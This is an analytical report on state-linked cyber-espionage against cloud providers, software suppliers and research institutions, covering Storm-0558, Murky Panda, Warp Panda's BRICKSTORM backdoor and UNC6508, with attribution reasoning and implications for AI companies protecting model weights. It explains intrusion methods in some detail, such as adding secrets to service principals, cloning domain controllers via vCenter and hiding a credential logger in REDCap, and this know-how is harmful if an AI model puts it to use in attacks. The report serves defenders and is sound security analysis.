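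The Board also reports that Google linked "at least one entity" tied to Storm-0558 to the 2011 RSA intrusion and to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. In its summary, the Board links Storm-0558 itself to both campaigns. One shared entity is weak evidence that a single group carried out all three attacks. But the methods match, since the Aurora group also looked for the source code of login systems and for the places where companies kept their keys.

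The link to China is probably right, but neither Microsoft nor the Board publicly named a ministry, unit or person. In August 2024 Microsoft renamed the group Antique Typhoon, and it reserves "Typhoon" names for Chinese groups.

### A theft that Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable. In this account, the consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. The snapshot should have left out the key, but a timing error let it in. Staff then moved the file to a less protected network for debugging, and Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough.

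The post declared the technical investigation finished, but Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. Microsoft realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, and admitted this to the Board in November. It did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Early in the review, Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The Board reasonably disagreed, because customers who believed the original account would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

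Microsoft still thinks that the key left the secure environment through operational errors and that the intruders got it through an engineer's account. The intruders certainly had access to an engineer's account. The engineer had worked for Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020, and Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. After the acquisition, Microsoft supplied corporate credentials for use on that device. Between April and August 2021, the intruders used a captured token to enter Microsoft's network, where they looked for documents about identity systems.

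This makes the 2021 intrusion a plausible explanation for the theft of the key, but Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two. The Board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

### The Board's criticisms and Microsoft's reply

The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It pointed to several measures that would each have stopped or limited the damage. Regular rotation would have retired the key before 2023, and a proper check on the key's type would have prevented it from opening business mailboxes. Microsoft could also have set an alarm for tokens its own systems had not produced, instead of depending on a customer to notice the intrusion.

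Other cloud companies had better protection. Where possible, Google recorded tokens in a database when it issued them, so a forged token would have no matching entry. Oracle required a separate key pair for each customer, which limits what a thief can do with one stolen key. The Board learned this from the companies, which compete with Microsoft and had an interest in looking good. But its main criticism doesn't depend on their accounts, because Microsoft already rotated its own business keys automatically.

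The Board also criticised Microsoft for its slow correction and for failing to spot the compromised device. It recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until security had improved substantially, and that all cloud providers stop charging extra for security logs.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to the Board's report at a congressional hearing in June 2024. His written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (Smith, 2024), accepted responsibility for every issue in the report and promised to make security part of performance reviews. *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (The Star, 2024) quoted him as accepting responsibility "without equivocation or hesitation", but *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (The Record, 2024) described him as accepting responsibility at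 times while also deflecting criticism.

### What Microsoft reports having changed

TechTarget reported that by September 2024 Microsoft was generating, storing and automatically rotating the signing keys of both identity systems in hardware security modules. These devices sign tokens on request without releasing the key, so a crash elsewhere should not expose it. But an intruder who took over the signing service might still be able to request signatures. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the consumer signing service had moved to confidential virtual machines, which shield their memory from the rest of the system. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign business tokens had moved too.

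Microsoft has also tried to stop its developers from writing their own token checks. In April 2025 one standard library checked 90% of the business tokens used by Microsoft's own applications, and by November it checked more than 94%. This is progress, but the remaining tokens still matter because the intruders in 2023 needed only one system with a faulty check. Microsoft now also requires teams to keep security logs for at least two years.

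These reforms are part of Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI), which has 28 objectives. Five were nearing completion in April 2025, although the summary at the top of SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Purges Dormant Azure Tenants, Rotates Keys to Prevent Repeat Nation-State Hack* suggested that all 28 were. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) again listed five as nearing completion. In Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives had reached their target and three more were nearing completion.

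Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant sign-in protects 99.97% of user and device pairs at the company. That would help against an intrusion like the one in 2021, but it would not stop an attacker with a forged token, which bypasses sign-in.

All these figures come from Microsoft. The reforms may not close the route the intruders took, because they address methods that Microsoft only "suspect[s]" were used. Automatic rotation is probably the most valuable reform, since it shortens the time a stolen key works, however the thief got it.

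### What an AI company inherits from its cloud provider

An AI company that stores its model weights in a rented cloud also relies on the provider's system to check which credentials are valid. Even if the company secures its own accounts well, someone who steals a sufficiently powerful key from the provider could take the weights. Storm-0558 is not known to have tried this.

Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems* describes a report by the American standards agency NIST on several incidents involving stolen keys or badly checked tokens. NIST blamed a combination of weak key protection, overly broad trust between systems and insufficient checks. A customer can fix the checks in software it writes itself but has little control over how the provider protects signing keys. Leaving the cloud would not necessarily be safer, because few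 AI companies could guard a signing key better than Google or Amazon.

The customer also depends on the provider's logs. The State Department could not have prevented the forgery, and it detected the intrusion only because it had paid for the log that revealed it. An AI company might find detection easier, because only a few programs should ever read its model weights, while many open a mailbox every day. But the alert would have to come quickly. The State Department's came a month after the earliest known access, and an intruder could copy the weights out in much less time.

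Before renting storage for its model weights, an AI company should therefore ask how often the provider rotates its signing keys, whether one key covers many customers, which access logs come with the service, and how long the provider keeps records of access to the keys themselves. The Board recommends keeping these records for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

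## Murky Panda and Warp Panda: entry through cloud suppliers and virtual servers

Murky Panda and Warp Panda are two of the Chinese groups that CrowdStrike says favour technology companies. They reach cloud accounts by more ordinary routes than Storm-0558, which forged its tokens with a key stolen from Microsoft, something few other groups are likely to manage. Murky Panda breaks into smaller suppliers to which the victim has given access. Warp Panda hides in the software that runs a company's virtual servers and gathers passwords and tokens from there.

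### How suppliers get access to a customer's cloud

A company that uses Microsoft's cloud has a tenant, its own separate part of Entra ID, which holds its user accounts and their permissions. Many of its suppliers also need access to the tenant. For example, an online bookkeeping service that records emailed invoices has to read the company's email.

Entra ID does this with two records. The supplier's tenant contains an application registration, which is a template for the supplier's program. Each customer's tenant contains a service principal, the account the program uses there, with the permissions that customer has granted. The supplier can attach a secret, in effect a password, to the registration. In its main account of Murky Panda, CrowdStrike explains that the same secret lets the supplier sign in as the service principal of every customer. A thief who steals the secret from a supplier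 with 500 customers can therefore enter all 500 tenants.

### The software provider's secret

In at least two cases that CrowdStrike analysed, Murky Panda used zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws exploited before a fix exists) to break into the cloud systems of companies that sell online software. It then worked out how each company's software reached its customers' data.

At least one of the providers used Entra ID for this. CrowdStrike thinks the intruders "almost certainly" obtained the secret attached to the provider's application registration. They signed in to customers' tenants as the application and read email. The attack did not depend on a mistake by customers' staff, and second factors could not stop it because programs sign in without them. The customers' logs would have shown an approved program using a genuine secret. The most likely clues were the address the program connected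 from and, if it did not normally read email, that it had started to.

### The reseller's administrative rights

Companies can also buy Microsoft's cloud services through a reseller, which Microsoft calls a cloud solution provider. The reseller usually has administrative rights in its customers' tenants so that it can support them. Under the older of two arrangements, everyone in the reseller's "Admin Agent" group has the most powerful role, Global Administrator, in every customer's tenant.

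Murky Panda took over an account in that group at one reseller. According to CrowdStrike, the intruders then did the following in a customer's tenant:

1. They created a new user.
2. They added this user to several existing groups. One of the groups carried the role of Application Administrator, which can add secrets to service principals.
3. They added secrets of their own to service principals that the customer already had, and signed in as those programs.
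4. Some of the programs could read email, which was probably what the intruders wanted. Others could add secrets to further programs, which gave the intruders a second way back in.

The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, dates what seems to be the same case to late 2024 and places the victim in North America.

The intruders were already Global Administrators, but they also added secrets to existing programs, probably to keep their access after being discovered. If the reseller had closed the stolen account, or the customer had deleted the new user, those secrets would still have worked. A company cleaning up after such an intrusion therefore has to check the secrets of all its programs as well as its employees' accounts.

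CrowdStrike says that only a few of the groups it tracks attack this way, but that companies monitor this route less than other routes, so such attacks may be more common than they appear. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told CyberScoop, another security news site, that a group which compromises a cloud solution provider can enter any tenant that has granted the provider access.

### Guessing passwords at 340 organisations

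Murky Panda's password-spraying campaign against more than 340 mostly American organisations was much cruder. In a report on the financial sector, CrowdStrike (2026) adds that the group used an obfuscation network of more than 150 machines in 36 countries. This spreads the guesses out so that no single address makes enough attempts to trigger a block. The group has probably also hijacked home and small-office routers in its targets' countries, so that a login at an American company would appear to come from an American household.

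The targets came from more than 30 sectors, with an average of about eleven organisations in each. This looks more like a search for weak passwords anywhere than an effort aimed at AI. CrowdStrike's technology report lists technology companies among the most affected, and its financial report lists financial services among the most frequently targeted, which could both be true of such a broad campaign.

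It is also somewhat uncertain whether Murky Panda made all the guesses. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* describes an obfuscation network, ORB28, which may be the same one. Murky Panda used ORB28 in mid-2025 to read an organisation's email, and CrowdStrike also saw large-scale password spraying from the network. But CrowdStrike had not determined whether Murky Panda was its only user. If other Chinese groups share the network, they could have made some of the guesses. By June 2026 CrowdStrike was attributing the whole campaign to Murky Panda, perhaps because it had found more evidence.

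### Below the virtual machines

Large companies usually run several servers on each physical machine. They do this with a hypervisor, a program that divides the machine into virtual ones that each behave like a separate computer. ESXi, from the software company VMware, is a widely used hypervisor. Administrators control many ESXi machines at once through another VMware product, vCenter.

Companies install security software inside their virtual machines, but ESXi and vCenter generally don't support it. Someone who controls vCenter can copy, start or delete any of the virtual machines it manages, including those with security software installed.

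CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* describes intrusions of this kind that the company identified in the summer of 2025 at American legal, technology and manufacturing organisations. Warp Panda often started with a device at the edge of the network, such as the VPN gateway that employees use to connect from home. It then moved to vCenter, using either valid credentials or flaws in vCenter. Once there, it sometimes created virtual machines that did not appear in vCenter's list, and shut them down after use.

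Control of vCenter also gives access to passwords. A domain controller is the server that stores the accounts for a company's Windows network, including scrambled versions of their passwords. Security software on that server would probably notice someone copying the account database, so Warp Panda instead used vCenter to clone the domain controller's entire virtual machine.

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trick in intrusions that Google-owned Mandiant investigated. The intruders never switched the clone on, so its security software never ran, and they read the account database straight from its disk. In one published log, the intruder began to clone a domain controller at 3:37 and deleted the copy 28 minutes later.

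### From virtual servers to cloud accounts

In late summer 2025, Warp Panda used its access at several organisations to enter their Microsoft cloud accounts, mainly for files and email. In one case it obtained session tokens, which keep a user signed in, probably by copying files from employees' browsers. It replayed the tokens through malware on the victim's servers, so the connection would have seemed to Microsoft to come from the company's network and from a user who had already passed two-factor authentication.

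Tokens expire, so the group also sought longer-lasting access. In at least one case, it signed in to an employee's account and registered a new authenticator app as a second factor. It could then generate the login codes that the account required.

CrowdStrike saw the group download files belonging to one victim's network engineering and incident response teams. The files would have helped the group find its way around the network and perhaps predict how the defenders would respond if they noticed the intrusion.

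In the cloud stage of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, the intruders used applications with permission to read every mailbox in the organisation, much as Murky Panda did. They chose the mailboxes of developers, system administrators and people whose work related to China's economic or espionage interests.

### BRICKSTORM and the 393 days

The malware in both sets of intrusions was BRICKSTORM, a backdoor program that lets an intruder return to a machine and control it. It can browse, upload and download files, and relay the intruder's traffic to other systems in the network. It often carries the name of a genuine vCenter process, and it reinstalls or restarts itself if interrupted.

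BRICKSTORM also disguises its communications. It looks up the addresses of its control servers through encrypted web requests, so the lookups don't appear in the company's usual records. Some of the control servers sit behind Cloudflare and Heroku, commercial services that many legitimate websites use. Warp Panda had two other programs, Junction and GuestConduit, which pass traffic between ESXi and its virtual machines over an internal channel. That traffic doesn't cross the company's network, where monitoring equipment might detect it.

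Mandiant found malware on one vCenter server that was set to stay dormant until a date months in the future. The intruders had planted it after the victim began investigating. A company that removed only the active malware and closed the investigation would have had the intruders back a few months later.

Yoder and colleagues report that the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. The median for all the espionage Mandiant investigated in 2025 was 122 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since a few very long intrusions can raise an average a lot without changing the median. But other investigators have reported similarly long intrusions, including one where Warp Panda kept its access for 22 months, from October 2023 to mid-2025.

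Many victims had kept their logs for less than 393 days, so by the time the intrusions were discovered, Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders had got in. It also never saw them use the same control domain or malware sample at two victims. Companies usually warn each other by sharing lists of known bad addresses and file hashes, but these are therefore nearly useless against this group. Defenders have to look for suspicious behaviour instead, such as a vCenter server connecting to the internet for anything other than updates.

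### What the American and Canadian agencies found

In December 2025 the American agencies CISA and NSA and their Canadian counterpart published an advisory on the malware, *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025). They analysed 11 samples and assessed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using BRICKSTORM for long-term access, mainly to government bodies and IT companies. Google attributes its cases less firmly, to "suspected China-nexus" clusters. The agencies may have had intelligence that Google lacked, but in the advisory's summary they do not explain how they reached their judgement or name the group responsible.

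The advisory describes one intrusion that CISA investigated. On 11 April 2024 the hackers used a web shell, a small script that runs commands sent through a web page, on one of the victim's public web servers. The same day they used the credentials of a service account, an account used by programs, to reach a domain controller in the outer part of the network, and copied its account database. The next day they used a second service account to reach a domain controller in the internal network. Its account database contained the credentials of a managed service provider, an outside company that runs other organisations' IT. The hackers used those credentials to enter vCenter and install BRICKSTORM, which they kept using until at least 3 September 2025, nearly 17 months later.

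So supplier access mattered in this case too, although here the hackers stole the supplier's credentials from the customer. They also took cryptographic keys from a server that issues sign-in tokens. If the signing key was among them, the hackers could have forged tokens for the organisation's own accounts, as Storm-0558 did across Microsoft's customers.

### Whether Warp Panda is UNC5221

Yoder and colleagues attribute the BRICKSTORM intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related clusters. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant called UNC5221 "the most prevalent adversary in the US over the past several years", according to Bloomberg Government's *'Most Prevalent' Chinese Hackers Target Tech, Law Firms* (2025). CrowdStrike attributes the BRICKSTORM intrusions it has seen to Warp Panda. The two names may refer to the same group, since the malware, the focus on vCenter, the kinds of victim and the dates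 all match.

*WARP PANDA deployed BRICKSTORM backdoor via VMware vCenter and ESXi*, a summary of CrowdStrike's findings by Singapore's communications regulator, IMDA, describes Warp Panda as "also known as UNC5221". CrowdStrike was more careful, writing that Warp Panda was the only group it had seen using BRICKSTORM, but that several related Chinese groups might have the malware.

Later evidence supports that caution. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues, also at Google, found that another suspected Chinese cluster, UNC6201, was also using BRICKSTORM. It had exploited a flaw in a Dell backup product since at least mid-2024. They report notable overlaps between UNC6201 and UNC5221 but still track them separately. Some of the activity that CrowdStrike attributes to Warp Panda may belong to UNC5221, and some to UNC6201 or a cluster that Google hasn't described.

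How either group relates to Silk Typhoon is also unclear. CrowdStrike writes that Murky Panda's activity "aligns with" what others call Silk Typhoon, which suggests a large overlap but not that the two are identical. CrowdStrike's *Warp Panda* profile gives a different Microsoft name for that group, Clay Typhoon. The Justice Department, however, lists Silk Typhoon and UNC5221 as names for one group, though Google disputes that they are the same.

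If the Justice Department is right in this dispute, its charges against alleged Silk Typhoon members also concern the group behind BRICKSTORM. If Google is right, nobody has publicly named a person behind the BRICKSTORM intrusions.

The link to China is better supported than the names are. Google, CrowdStrike and the three agencies each examined their own set of intrusions and reached the same conclusion. The intruders in Mandiant's cases cloned virtual machines mostly between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China. Their interest in people who work on issues of concern to China is better evidence than these hours.

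### What the intruders took

Many of the victims were technology companies. Murky Panda's victims included at least two software providers, a Microsoft reseller and several IT services firms. Warp Panda's included American technology companies, and Mandiant's cases included software providers, outsourcing firms and other technology companies. The published accounts do not name any of them.

The intruders are known to have stolen email, passwords, network documents and source code. In several of Mandiant's cases, they logged in to the victim's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories. Yoder and colleagues suggest that such material could help the hackers find zero-day vulnerabilities.

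CrowdStrike, Google and the agencies do not report the theft of model weights, training code or AI research in these intrusions. That is weak evidence that none occurred, because a technology company's repositories in 2025 could easily have included AI code. Still, the intruders' known targets, such as the mailboxes of system administrators and of people who work on China, fit conventional espionage better than an effort to steal AI technology.

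### The charges and sanctions of 2025

In March 2025, American prosecutors charged two men, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai, as members of APT27, or Silk Typhoon. The US Treasury had sanctioned Yin in January over the intrusion into its own network, and it sanctioned Zhou and his company, Shanghai Heiying, in March. The State Department offered up to $2 million for information leading to the arrest and conviction of each man.

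Sanctions freeze any property the person has under American jurisdiction and forbid Americans to do business with him. The Treasury can impose them without a trial, so they show what the government believes without testing it in court. They probably have little effect on a hacker in China unless he wants to travel, hold money abroad or sell to foreign customers. Both men were at large when prosecutors announced the charges, and a trial is unlikely while they stay in China, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

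### The arrest of Xu Zewei

Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025 at the request of the United States, and Italy extradited him on 25 April 2026. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on China, called this a rare case of a Chinese hacker appearing before an American court.

The nine counts concern intrusions between February 2020 and June 2021. Prosecutors allege that Xu first stole COVID-19 research from American universities, then took part in Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Hafnium was also Microsoft's earlier name for Silk Typhoon. The FBI says the campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

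According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock and took orders from officers of the Shanghai State Security Bureau, part of the MSS. On 19 February 2020 he allegedly confirmed to an officer that he had broken into a university in Texas. On 22 February the officer told him which researchers' mailboxes to open, and Xu later reported that he had their contents. He and others also allegedly searched email stolen from a law firm for terms including "Chinese sources" and "MSS".

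Xu pleaded not guilty on 27 April 2026. He says the Italian police detained the wrong man, as Cluley (2026) reports in *Alleged Silk Typhoon hacker extradited to the United States to face charges*. At the time, he was in custody in Houston, with a detention hearing set for 30 April, and his co-defendant, Zhang Yu, was still at large.

### What an indictment adds, and what only a trial can test

A security company can usually show that intrusions resemble one another and that the victims would interest China. The indictment of Xu alleges that an intelligence officer gave him an instruction and that he reported carrying it out. Security companies' reports almost never contain such evidence. If the messages are genuine, they show that the university intrusion was state-sponsored. State sponsorship can be hard to establish when the hacking is done by a contractor such as i-Soon.

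But a grand jury, which approves an indictment, normally hears only the prosecution's side and needs to find only probable cause. At a trial, Xu's lawyers could ask how the FBI obtained the messages, whether anyone had altered them, and how investigators know that Xu wrote them. The last question is central to his defence. They could also challenge the claim that the people giving the orders were MSS officers.

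Even if Xu is convicted, the role of the Chinese state might not be fully tested in court. He is charged with wire fraud, unauthorised access, damage to computers and identity theft, and a jury could find him guilty on every count without deciding who employed him. If he pleaded guilty instead, most of the evidence might never become public.

The case also provides little evidence about the cloud intrusions. Xu's alleged offences ended in June 2021, whereas CrowdStrike dates the start of Murky Panda's activity to 2023 at the latest. Linking the two requires assuming that Hafnium became Silk Typhoon, that Silk Typhoon is largely Murky Panda, and that the group still worked for the same ministry two or more years later. Each assumption is plausible, but the indictment is evidence only for the earlier activity.

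### China's denials and counter-accusations

The Chinese government denies responsibility for these intrusions. When the US Treasury disclosed in December 2024 that hackers had entered its network, China's foreign ministry said the accusation was groundless and lacked evidence. The complaint about evidence was fair at the time, because the Treasury had published very little. The charges against Yin about two months later partly addressed this complaint by linking him to the servers.

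The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), a Chinese state body, has made more detailed rebuttals. In three reports in 2024, it argued that American agencies and companies had invented Volt Typhoon, a group they accuse of preparing to sabotage American infrastructure. CVERC cited research by the security companies ThreatMon and Trellix into a ransomware gang called Dark Power, and argued that shared internet addresses pointed to criminals. Both companies said CVERC had misrepresented their research.

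Shared addresses are weak evidence, and Western companies should treat them that way in their own reports, as CrowdStrike did when it left open who else uses ORB28. But CVERC's argument concerns Volt Typhoon, which is a different group from Murky Panda and Warp Panda, so it would not clear either of them even if it were right.

Chinese authorities also accuse the United States of hacking China. In 2022 CVERC and the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 blamed the NSA for an intrusion at Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three alleged NSA employees over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games.

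Some of these accusations may well be true. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had broken into the network of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. But American hacking of China is not evidence of who read the email of Murky Panda's victims. The Harbin police have also named suspects who are unlikely to stand trial, so their evidence is as untested as the American case against Yin and Zhou.

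## UNC6508: the search for AI research in medical and military institutions

Between September 2023 and November 2025, a China-nexus activity cluster that Google calls UNC6508 broke into medical research institutions in the United States and Canada. At one of them, Google found the search terms the intruders used to select emails, and these terms covered artificial intelligence among other subjects. The published accounts of Storm-0558, Murky Panda and Warp Panda contain nothing comparable. UNC6508 is therefore the clearest published case of a China-nexus group seeking AI research by name, although none of the targets Google describes was an AI company.

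Google disclosed the campaign in June 2026. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) lists the targets as clinical providers, academic medical centres, professional bodies, health regulators and military health institutions. The "military research" in news reports therefore seems to mean mostly military medicine rather than weapons laboratories. Google did not name the organisations (Vicens, *Chinese-linked hackers targeted U.S.,Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says*, 2026).

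### A password recorder in the survey software

Whitsell and colleagues describe in detail one intrusion at a medical research university. The intrusion started on a server running REDCap, a program that medical researchers use to build surveys and databases. A hospital might use it to collect weekly reports from patients in a drug trial, so the server often has to be reachable from the internet.

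The intruders got into the server in September 2023. They looked for the passwords of its database and service accounts, and installed a web shell that let them upload files. Three months later they added INFINITERED, custom malware that was embedded in REDCap's own files.

INFINITERED recorded the username and password of everyone who logged in. It encrypted them with REDCap's encryption function and hid them in the database table that tracks logged-in users, as entries set to expire after 60 days. An administrator who glanced at the table would probably have mistaken them for ordinary sessions.

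To collect the passwords, the intruders visited the server with a specially marked cookie, a small piece of data that a browser sends with each request. INFINITERED checked for the mark whenever anyone loaded a page and, if it found it, decrypted and ran the instructions in the rest of the cookie. The intruders could fetch the stored passwords and then delete them, query the research database or run other commands. A defender watching for suspicious outgoing connections would have noticed little, because the instructions arrived as ordinary web traffic.

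The INFINITERED malware survived upgrades to REDCap. An upgrade normally replaces a program's files, including any that an intruder has altered. But when an administrator started one, INFINITERED opened the package containing the new version and copied its own code into three of the files before REDCap installed them, so each upgrade reinstalled the malware. It took extra steps on servers that used Elastic Beanstalk, an Amazon service for hosting web applications.

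### A mail rule called "Patroit"

More than a year after the first break-in, the intruders used passwords recorded in REDCap to log in to an administrator account on the university's wider systems. They could do this because someone had used the same password for both. Google's advice to require a second factor for such accounts suggests that this one had none, though Whitsell and colleagues don't say so directly.

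Email administrators at a company or university can write content compliance rules, which check every message for particular words or patterns. A hospital might use one to stop staff from emailing patient records to outsiders. The intruders added a rule named "Patroit", apparently a misspelling of "patriot". Whenever someone sent or received a message that matched the rule's list of terms, the mail system sent a blind copy to a Gmail account that the intruders controlled.

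Neither the sender nor the recipient would have seen any sign of this. The intruders could get new messages without logging in again or putting malware on anyone's computer. Changing the administrator's password wouldn't have stopped the copying, because the rule would have stayed in place. Google had not previously seen a China-nexus group steal email this way. The security team for Workspace, Google's office software, took part in the investigation, so the university probably used Google for its email.

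The intruders were active at the university for about 26 months, about twice the 393-day average for the BRICKSTORM intrusions. Google writes that these intruders went undetected for "over a year", and the headline on Vicens's article gives a year, but both understate the intrusion's length.

### How large a part AI had

The group wanted material on national security, command operations in the Indo-Pacific, AI, uncrewed vehicles such as drones, offensive cyber programmes and medical research. The list also contained the work email addresses and phone numbers of people in organisations working on these subjects, so a message from one of them could match regardless of its topic.

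The evidence suggests that AI was a real interest for UNC6508 but probably not its main one. Whitsell and colleagues report that most of the terms concerned defence and technology, but they give no separate figure for AI. AI comes first in their full title but third in their summary of what the group sought. That summary can be read as describing the whole list as defence intelligence. If so, the group may have cared more about military uses of AI than about the methods behind commercial chatbots.

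Later coverage gave AI more weight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group "specifically targets proprietary AI research". That article summarises a Google report on AI-related threats, which would naturally concentrate on the AI part of the campaign, so the new emphasis probably doesn't mean that the group's priorities had changed.

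Most of these search terms are odd choices for a medical university. Its staff might well write about AI that reads X-rays, but few would discuss drones or military strategy. Whitsell and colleagues think the breadth of the list may mean that the group had targets beyond the medical institutions they identified. The intruders may have used one list for many victims and added the AI terms for other targets. Several terms were misspelled, which suggests that someone maintained the list by hand.

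Google also doesn't report what the copied messages contained, so its description of a continuous stream of stolen email doesn't establish that the group obtained any valuable AI work. There is better evidence that some criminals have stolen such work. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a healthcare organisation that lost drug research and a proprietary AI model to extortionists, who threatened to publish both. So medical institutions do have AI worth stealing.

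### What Google could not establish

Google could not confirm how the intruders first got into the university's REDCap server. REDCap lets administrators keep old versions running beside the current one, and Google saw the group searching for vulnerable old versions at several organisations. REDCap received several patches for critical flaws during 2023, according to CyberScoop's *Google exposes China espionage group that’s been lurking in networks undetected*. The intruders could plausibly have got in through an old version with one of these flaws, but they might instead have used a previously unknown flaw or a stolen password.

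Google doesn't know how many organisations the group broke into either. It found INFINITERED at "multiple organizations" across the two countries and was still investigating several unconfirmed cases in June 2026. Patrick Whitsell told CyberScoop that the known victims were probably "only a fraction of a larger campaign", based on the breadth of the search terms and the group's success in avoiding detection. Both make undiscovered victims likely, but they are little help in estimating the number.

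The extent of the theft is less certain than the number of break-ins. Whitsell and colleagues describe the full intrusion, from the survey server to the mail rule, only for the university. At the other organisations where they found INFINITERED, the intruders could record passwords and may or may not have read email.

### What Google's "high confidence" covers

Whitsell and colleagues attribute the activity to UNC6508 "with high confidence". UNC6508 is Google's own label for a set of intrusions, so their confidence is that this activity belongs in that set, not that the Chinese state was responsible. That is the first of the three claims that make up an attribution, and it would still be true if the hackers turned out to be Russian.

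Google gives three grounds for attributing the intrusions to one group. The strongest is the repeated use of INFINITERED on REDCap servers. The malware targets one fairly specialised program, and Google doesn't report any other group using it. Two unrelated groups are unlikely to have written the same code, although one could have got it from the other or from a shared supplier.

The second ground is overlapping infrastructure, which is harder to assess because Google doesn't specify what overlapped. A private server used in two intrusions would be good evidence that the same group carried out both, but a hijacked router in an obfuscation network would be much weaker evidence. UNC6508 relied heavily on such networks.

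Google's third ground is that the group consistently targeted medical research and defence. The medical targeting is weak evidence, because medical researchers are the main users of REDCap and anyone who specialised in attacking it would have similar victims. The interest in defence is more distinctive. High confidence in this claim seems fair, mainly because of the malware.

UNC6508 doesn't overlap with any publicly known group, according to CyberScoop, and The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers targeted US, Canadian research facilities for a year, Google says* (2026) describes it as relatively new and little known. Google therefore lacked a public record of earlier victims for comparison, which Microsoft had for Storm-0558.

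### The clues that point to China

The published case for linking UNC6508 to China rests mainly on what the group wanted. Whitsell and colleagues assess that its priorities are "aligned with the strategic interests of the People's Republic of China", but they don't give a confidence level.

The terms about the Indo-Pacific are decent evidence of Chinese involvement, because China has an obvious interest in American military plans for the region, particularly for a war over Taiwan. But Russia and North Korea would want much of the same material. The interest in AI and drones helps very little with attribution, since almost every large intelligence service wants to know about both.

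The most specific clue is the word "Chikungunya", the name of a mosquito-borne virus. An outbreak began in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong in July 2025, while the intruders were still active at the university. Chikungunya was the only specific pathogen that Google singled out, on a list mostly about defence and technology. It looks as if someone added it for a particular reason, and the outbreak would be a good one.

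However, the virus is common in many warm countries. India has suffered from it for years and is also closely interested in American strategy in the Indo-Pacific. There is no particular reason to suspect India, but the list of terms fits it fairly well too, which shows the limits of reasoning from motives. It would help a lot to know when the intruders added the word, but Whitsell and colleagues don't give the date. If they added it within days of the first reports from Guangdong, the timing would be hard to explain without the outbreak. If it had been there since 2024, the outbreak would be irrelevant.

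The intruders used only American internet addresses to access the Gmail account and to log in as the administrator. One administrator login came through a hijacked Asus router. The addresses belong to an obfuscation network. Google notes that China-nexus groups now often use such networks, which is slight evidence that the intruders were Chinese, but hackers from other countries can hijack American routers too.

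The intruders got the Gmail account from a service that creates accounts in bulk and used it only to receive stolen email, so it had no obvious connection to a person or an earlier operation. The misspelling "Patroit" isn't good evidence that English was their second language, because native speakers make the same mistake.

China still seems the most likely culprit, since it fits every clue and the alternatives fit only some. But the public evidence is weaker than for BRICKSTORM, because only Google has published a judgement. Outsiders can't tell whether Google has more evidence than it published, but it may well have, since it worked with the victims and runs the email service that received the stolen messages.

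The third claim, about who within China was responsible, is almost entirely open. Whitsell and colleagues name no ministry, company or person. A list that ranges from military commands to a tropical disease could come from a single agency with broad duties, or from a contractor like i-Soon with several customers. Whitsell told CyberScoop there was some evidence that UNC6508 is a large group with several sub-teams, but Google had not confirmed this.

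Google's June report describes UNC6508 as "PRC-nexus". News outlets were less cautious, though they may be right. CyberScoop writes that the group works "at the behest of China's government", and Infosecurity Magazine calls it a "nation-state actor".

### Open-weight models in victims' clouds

UNC6508 appeared again in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September. This time Google suspected the group of installing AI models on cloud machines it had broken into. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), the group used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download.

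The word "suspected" seems to apply mainly to who deployed the models. SiliconANGLE writes that Google observed the models being deployed, and Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*, writes that Google suspects UNC6508 of deploying them. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* omits this doubt and reports that Google observed UNC6508 itself using the model.

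Gizmodo also quotes Google as saying that the group "continues to research how to set up and use AI tools". This research included running open models locally and looking for vulnerabilities in AI models. The group therefore seems interested in using AI and possibly attacking it, as well as stealing AI research.

### Why AI providers cannot see this

A hacker who uses a commercial model such as Gemini through its API sends every request to the company that runs it. The company can search the requests for signs of hacking, close the account and sometimes work out who is behind it. SiliconANGLE describes an example from the same Google report, in which an alleged China-linked espionage group used Gemini to design a system to carry out the early stages of an intrusion by itself. The group never got it working, and Google disabled the accounts and other resources involved.

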